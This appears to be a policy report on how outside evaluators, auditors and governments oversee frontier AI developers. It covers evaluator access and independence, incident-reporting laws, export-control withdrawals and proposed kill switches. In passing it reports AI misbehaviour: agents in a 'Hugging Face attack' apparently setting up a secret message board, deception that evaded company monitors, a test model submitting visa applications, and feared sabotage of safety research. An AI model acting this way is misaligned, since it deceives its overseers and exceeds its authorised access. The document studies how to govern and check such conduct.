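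Another weakness is that testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Companies can give testers access sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

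Short tests also leave evaluators little time to deal with anything unexpected. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Evaluators need to keep their test prompts secret from the company being tested, because a company that knows the prompts can train its model to answer them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

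### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer starts from the company's argument and looks for weak steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in several steps that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and severe undiscovered misalignment that affects a model in every situation is very unlikely. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations would also do little harm on average, and safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

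On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

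METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models of 15 July was low, but its main reason was different. METR thought the risk was low mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, Anthropic cannot apply its July conclusion to a much more capable model, even if all its safeguards stay in place.

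METR also called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, sets out its objections:

- Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. It missed some forms of deception that later appeared in real incidents.
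- Some of those incidents also matched the situation-specific misalignment that Anthropic had considered unlikely, which cast doubt on the whole argument that such events would be rare.
- The private version described worrying behaviour in the past and how the monitors had responded. After reading it, METR thought the monitoring was weaker, and sabotage of safety research more likely, than public information suggested.

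METR was therefore not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk if there had been one. It recommended testing the whole monitoring system against simulated attacks, adding a risk pathway in which AI corrupts the company's own safety decisions, and publishing four of the passages Anthropic had withheld.

The review is good evidence about the quality of the argument but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because METR had to take Anthropic's data as given. METR's reviews can still change what a company claims. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines they had discussed.

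A thorough review takes a lot of work from both the reviewer and the company. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the February report's section on chemical and biological weapons, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's assessment that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but quite uncertain.

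### Auditing a company against its promises

An auditor needs a rule precise enough to tell whether it has been broken. "We monitor our agents" is hard to check, but an auditor can check a promise to monitor every agent with access to model weights by comparing a list of those agents with the monitoring logs. Such checks find problems that no test of the model would reveal. One topic that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* takes from the August report is an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An auditor would want to know how long this went on, who found it, and whether there were other cases.

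The auditing organisation AVERI launched in January 2026 and is led by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In its framework, AVERI defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to act more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, outside researchers could help write standards, and everyone could see which evaluators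 do careful work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more structured approach in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This makes it easier to judge whether the company passed, but it also lets the company choose what assessors examine, because an assessor who checks only the claims may never look at a danger the company left out. For now, Cotra's approach seems better for discovering dangers, and Apollo's for checking promises once a developer or regulator has written precise ones.

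### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. The details below come from the evaluators' announcements and from OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), training data, test results, monitoring systems |
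| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training | The internals of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety arguments |

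Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by its staff, starting in early December, and plans for a broader assessment in early 2027. Both periods are much longer than the ten days METR had with Mythos 5.1, but neither is continuous oversight.

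OpenAI agreed a topic with each assessor. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the one training run it is assessing. Transluce can request more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

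**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security. Goodfire has the most obvious commercial tie, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the work may well make models safer without giving outsiders much oversight.

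If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first raise the matter with its contact there. It can then go to executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and it can approach the committee directly if that fails. This gives Transluce a route past management, since the committee can halt a release, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI group. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

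**Publication.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can have intellectual property and other non-public information removed. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

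These terms are considerably better than those in the sample contracts OpenAI published in November 2025, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI had not changed any of METR's conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

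The rule on internal-only models is the pilot's worst restriction. If Transluce found another unreleased model behaving like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, it could give the full finding to the Safety and Security Committee but could not tell the public. Nobody outside OpenAI and its Foundation could then judge how the committee responded.

### What Altman promised and what Anthropic delivered

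In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot and thinks it may fulfil the company's commitments under the White House accord, but he does not think it fulfils Altman's promise.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation,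 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The rule on contacts could do more damage than the lack of access to Slack, because logs can partly replace missing messages, but an evaluator cannot ask about a problem it doesn't know exists. An employee who knows about a problem may not want their employer to learn that they approached an evaluator, especially weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over confidential information.

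Anthropic has come much closer to keeping the promise, at least for one evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has encouraged employees to speak to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models.

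METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can then state how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest access level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Even this arrangement has a short and mixed record. METR wrote its October review under the old terms. Its heavily redacted assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research came out three weeks after the announcement. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

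### Five questions about independence

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it for money or operations. This is a reasonable start, but an evaluator could meet the definition even if the company chose it, told it what to study and deleted its main finding. The table adds questions about those powers and applies them to OpenAI's pilot and to Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

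| Question | A strong answer | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Someone with no stake in the result | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | They are discussing a trial that METR would partly fund |
| Who chooses the assessor? | A regulator, or another body outside the company | OpenAI, down to Transluce's individual staff | Anthropic |
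| Who sets the scope? | The assessor | OpenAI and the assessor agree it, and OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access | METR has broad access, with listed exclusions |
| Who can suppress findings? | Nobody, apart from narrow redactions that an outsider reviews | OpenAI can remove confidential material, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models | Anthropic cannot block a report, but decides which redactions fit the agreed categories |
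| What follows from a bad result? | The company must fix the problem or stop | Transluce's full findings go to a committee that can halt a release | METR can publish its analysis |

The pilot does best on payment, at least for Transluce, and fairly well on suppression, because the assessors can reveal that OpenAI has withheld something. It does poorly on choice and scope. It has one advantage over Anthropic's arrangement on the last question, because a body that can stop a release will receive Transluce's complete findings. But Transluce's terms don't require that body to act.

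Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rates Anthropic's arrangement lower than the table does. He argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that many of METR's people would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of those employees. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's critical reviews in the autumn. Those reviews suggest that the ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, but they don't weaken his point that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

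Control over publication can matter more than the skill of the assessors. Suppose, for illustration, that five organisations examine a model with a serious flaw, and each independently has an 80% chance of finding it. If all five can publish, the chance that the public never learns of the flaw is 0.03% (0.2⁵). But if the company can publish only the most favourable report, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it will have one that misses the flaw, and that chance rises with each assessor it hires. An overseer who sees one good report should always ask how many others the company commissioned.

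### Security, trade secrets and the case for limits

Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who works with several developers could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another, and a small non-profit may be easier to hack than a frontier developer. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because a leak would be damaging and the information is usually of little use in assessing risk, but it will share such details if they turn out to matter. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication of a flaw that an attacker could exploit protects the public as well as the company.

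Critics accept some secrecy but object to the company deciding what is kept secret. Von Arx argues that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Cotra worries that without the evidence behind a verdict, other scientists cannot tell a good investigation from a friendly one. She says METR's Hugging Face report was fairly close to fully open, even though METR did not publish its prompts or code.

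A company can protect a secret by limiting what assessors publish or what they see. Limiting publication keeps some evidence from readers, but the assessors can still use all of it to reach their conclusion. Limiting what assessors see makes their conclusion less reliable, and they may not know by how much. Companies should therefore limit publication rather than access wherever they can. One safe way to do this is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which gives a small team broad access under an enforceable contract and keeps METR's other staff away from that team's work. OpenAI already screens Transluce's people, so security alone does not justify making embedded assessors get permission to hear what an employee wants to tell them.

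Trade secrets are the weakest reason for hiding a safety result, because an assessor can usually publish the result without the confidential details behind it. When the result can't be separated from the secret, as with some of METR's evidence on research speed, an outside arbitrator could decide what to remove, but neither company has let anyone outside make that decision.

### What foundations and other funders can pay for

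Evaluators need funding, and the AI companies have most of the money. Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from governments or from a pool with many contributors. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation and safety testing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. An assessor that earns large fees from a developer may be reluctant to risk losing them, even if no single payment depends on the result of an evaluation.

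A philanthropic foundation can reduce that dependence by paying evaluators' salaries for several years, so that they can refuse bad terms. It can also pay for work that needs no company's permission, such as Transluce's search of open web data for misbehaving agents. Research on how to tell whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour would help every evaluator, but whoever does it first may earn little from it.

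A foundation can fund an evaluator but cannot force a developer to give that evaluator access. Foundations can also have conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. An evaluator that relied on grants from that fund would benefit from a high Anthropic share price for as long as the fund kept the shares. If one foundation supported most of the field, its grantees might also share its blind spots or avoid criticising the projects it favoured.

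A funder that supports several evaluators can improve the terms they get from companies. An evaluator that acts alone in demanding the right to publish a bad result may lose the work to a less demanding competitor. The funder could require every evaluator it supports to insist on the same minimum terms: no company veto over conclusions, an outside arbitrator for redactions, and publication of every refused request. A company that rejected those terms would have to use evaluators the funder does not support.

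## What national governments can require, forbid and take over

Only a government can force a developer to accept good terms for evaluations, although a foundation can help evaluators refuse bad ones. The table lists the main tools governments have, from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Decision points it reaches | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Any that the company agrees to | The US Joint Commitment, the UK's Dumfries House Principles |
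| Disclosure and incident reporting | Most of them, but usually after the decision | California, the European Union, and New York from January 2027 |
| Required audits | Testing, monitoring and internal deployment, if auditors can see the records | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Liability | All of them, but only by changing what the company expects to pay | Ordinary courts, under laws that mostly predate AI agents |
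| Prior approval | Whichever step needs permission | No US law requires it for frontier AI, though critics say it exists in practice |
| Orders to halt | Mainly release and withdrawal so far | US export controls, EU powers to restrict or recall a model |
| Public ownership | All of them | None of the leading developers |

A government's stronger powers depend on its weaker ones. An official needs a reason to halt a training run, and that reason will usually come from an incident report, an audit or a worried employee.

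### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking other systems.

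Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A promise makes no difference unless breaking it would hurt a company more than racing its competitors would help it. Public embarrassment might hurt that much, but only if outsiders can tell that a company has broken its promise.

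That was hard to do in September, because the commitment had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some in early December. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

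Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is progress, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve for a narrow audit that takes two years and still meet the hiring deadline.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Londono's and Pascal's views are compatible if the commitment is a first draft of a law, but the danger is that it becomes a reason not to write one.

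Britain has also collected promises from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name refers to artificial intelligence, not specifically to AI far beyond human ability, because in September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

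Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology programme. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton has said that recommendations will cover how agencies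 can respond better with powers they already hold.

February 2027 is also the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, so there may be little time to act on the report.

The force may do more good through a smaller task. Emil Michael, its vice chair from the Pentagon, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the first case, an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The force's leaders then warned all developers that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not say what the penalty would be.

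### Reporting laws in three states and the EU

Laws with penalties exist elsewhere. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the state laws on frontier AI called that summer's hacking incidents a warning shot, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

| Law | Who has the main duties | Starts | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
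| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
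| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Have an independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 for these models | Report serious incidents without undue delay; a code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California and New York also require developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. The states can penalize developers that break their own published rules. The laws do not specify how strict these rules must be, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed a law in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

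The penalties differ far more than the duties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while 3% of its revenue is $1.5 billion. The state fines give a company of that size little reason to comply, so it will follow those laws to protect its reputation or because its staff think it should.

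California's SB 53 covers internal deployment. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. New York has since rewritten much of its law to match California's. The EU law mainly applies once a provider puts a model on the market. The code of practice asks signatories to assess a model's risks throughout its development, but a research model that a company never sells, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, could largely escape the EU's rules.

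California's definition of an incident also has a gap. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened: injury or death after someone steals or alters the weights, injury or death after a loss of control, or damage from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that set up a secret message board were deceiving OpenAI, and the dispute could last much longer than the 15-day reporting deadline.

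A better definition would cover the agent's actions rather than their results. An example is "an agent gained access to a system that its operator had not authorised". Staff can recognise such an event on the day it happens, and the definition includes the near misses from which an overseer can learn the most.

Congress could override the state laws. In June a bipartisan draft bill proposed a federal framework that would temporarily replace certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Developers reasonably object to following a different reporting deadline in each state. But a federal law with weaker rules than the states' would reduce current oversight.

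### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Liability does not require a regulator. People who are harmed can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful in every decision, including those no inspector will see.

OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse it of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. If a court accepted that excuse, developers would become less liable as their agents became more independent, which would be a bad incentive. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws might apply.

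Courts award damages only for harm that has happened, so a company pays nothing for a risk that causes none. Suppose a developer takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and has $100 billion to pay with. If the damage occurs, the developer can pay for only a tenth of it. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is $1 billion. This is the same small share of the loss as in the earlier example, where the developer went ahead when society would have waited.

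Congress could narrow the gap by requiring developers to carry insurance, since an insurer would want to inspect what it was covering. Insurers can pay only so much too, so liability still works best for harms such as corporate hacking and data theft, where the victims can identify themselves and someone can afford to pay them.

### What government testers can see

Government testing institutes have access to models that the public does not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, CAISI staff can test models before release, including versions with weaker safeguards, and can do so in classified facilities. A private evaluator would struggle to match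 the classified testing, because some tests of hacking or weapons knowledge rely on secret information.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review period before release. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

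Even a cooperative developer therefore shows the government a nearly finished model, but not the training run that produced it or how the company's staff use it. Thirty days is longer than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, but both periods come at the same late stage of development.

Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can block a release by its own decision, but CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which can. The department administers export controls, and in June 2026 it used them to cut off foreign users' access to two frontier models. The warning that led to this apparently came from outside CAISI. Public reporting suggests that a US company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A government that relies on such tips will hear most about companies with well-connected rivals.

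Outsiders cannot judge the review process. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for vetting models and to share it only with companies that might take part. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to release the framework so that Congress could use it to write a law. The test questions should stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide who decides, how long they have, and what happens to a model that fails.

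### Research review boards

A stricter government could require developers to get permission before they begin work. Barrett and Baum's fault tree includes review boards as a way to block dangerous projects. Biologists have worked under such boards for years.

A 2014 US government policy required research institutions that took federal money for the life sciences to identify experiments with any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins. If an experiment might also have one of seven listed effects, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, a committee at the institution weighed the risks and benefits. The institution and the funding agency then agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal funding. The government has since revised the rules several times and added a separate pre-funding review for work that might create more dangerous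 pandemic germs.

This two-part trigger is worth copying. Most experiments never reach the committee, because staff can quickly see that they involve no listed germ or no listed effect. An AI version could require review only when a project uses a large amount of computing power and involves a step on a short list of risky ones: letting a model do AI research with little supervision, giving test agents a route to the internet, or restarting a run after a serious alert. The board would then review a few dozen decisions a year instead of every task that staff give an agent.

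The biology rules rely on the threat of withholding federal grants, which university laboratories need but frontier developers don't. An AI board would instead need legal authority, or control over something that developers cannot do without, such as chips.

Review boards can fail in three ways, and biology has examples of each:

- **Misjudged risk.** In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board told journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind about revised versions of both papers within months. By the time the board saw the work, the federal government had paid for it and the scientists had finished it.
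- **Secret projects.** The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them.
- **Work abroad.** One of the bird flu teams was in Rotterdam, where American officials could offer advice but not give orders. The Dutch government made the lead scientist apply for an export licence before he could publish.

Suppose that five proposed AI projects are dangerous. A board that recognises 80% of the dangerous projects it reviews would block an average of four if it reviewed all five, but only 2.4 if two stayed secret or moved abroad. Raising the board's recognition rate to 95% would increase that average to only about 2.9, whereas bringing the two missing projects under review would increase it to 4. A government setting up a board should therefore pay at least as much attention to preventing projects from avoiding review as to choosing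 the board's members.

AI development is harder to hide than biological research in one respect, because a large training run needs a data centre with a conspicuous electricity supply. Governments will lose some of this advantage if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

Such a board could apply a standard from the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a July bill in Congress. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition covers models that are "made available or used" in commerce, so it might reach some internal deployment. But it compares a release with no release, when the alternative is often a safer release next year. A board should ask whether the benefits of going ahead now outweigh those of going ahead later.

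### The order that withdrew Fable and Mythos

The US government has already stopped a release, using a power that Congress created for a different purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company withdrew both models for everyone.

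Two weeks later, the department let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions the following week, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, DW reported.

The episode shows that a government can act within a day when it wants to. It also shows that export controls are poorly suited to overseeing AI development. They restrict who can receive a technology, so this order did nothing to stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models or training new ones. The same order would barely have affected an unreleased model, which could have been just as dangerous.

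The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the question of whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to an AI model and receives a reply. The government cited national security authorities in the order but did not initially publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

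Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants this done through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

The order apparently influenced OpenAI, which two weeks later, on 26 June, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that when companies have just seen what can happen to one of them, a review is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument is convincing. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had a strong reason not to.

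The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports.

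That fine is probably too small. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion by July. If they split this evenly, each made about $137 million a day, so either company could keep running and pay the fine with a seventh of its revenue. Tom's Hardware also describes the trigger as a *deployed* model causing catastrophic harm. That trigger might come too late and might not cover a model in training. The requirement to build a working off switch is the more valuable part of the bill, because an order to stop is useless if nobody can carry it out.

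Congress has not passed either bill, and both will lapse in early January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report, and that consensus was hard to reach.

### Taking over a project

Public ownership would give the government control over every decision, including whether to start development. The United States has done something similar. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government took control of the plants that made nuclear fuel for weapons and was the only legal owner of the material until 1964.

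A state-owned project would have no shareholders or sales to protect. That removes much of the difference between the developer's losses and society's, which was the main argument for giving outsiders authority over a private company. But if a government builds superintelligence itself, someone else has to oversee the government. A president who fears that another country will build it first may rush as much as any chief executive, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice mistakes in a secret project. Public bodies do make mistakes, as the AI Security Institute's accident in July 2026 showed.

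A takeover might also fail because a government can seize chips and weights but cannot make researchers stay, and some would move to competitors or abroad. A cheaper alternative is to put government inspectors inside private companies and take over only in an emergency.

Barrett and Baum also list covert action against dangerous projects as an option, but they warn that sabotage could start a conflict with the country that hosts the project and would lead other projects to hide.

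### Losing the ability to stop

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by the time they decide to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence and has published proposals for an international agreement to halt its development.

Barnett starts from a plan for restraint in which governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into data centres they can monitor, track new chips as factories make them, and restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. People could continue to use existing AI. The plan targets training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, which makes training much easier to detect.

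He then identifies 15 developments that could ruin the plan, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need less computing power; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
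| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspection; a lack of deterrence |

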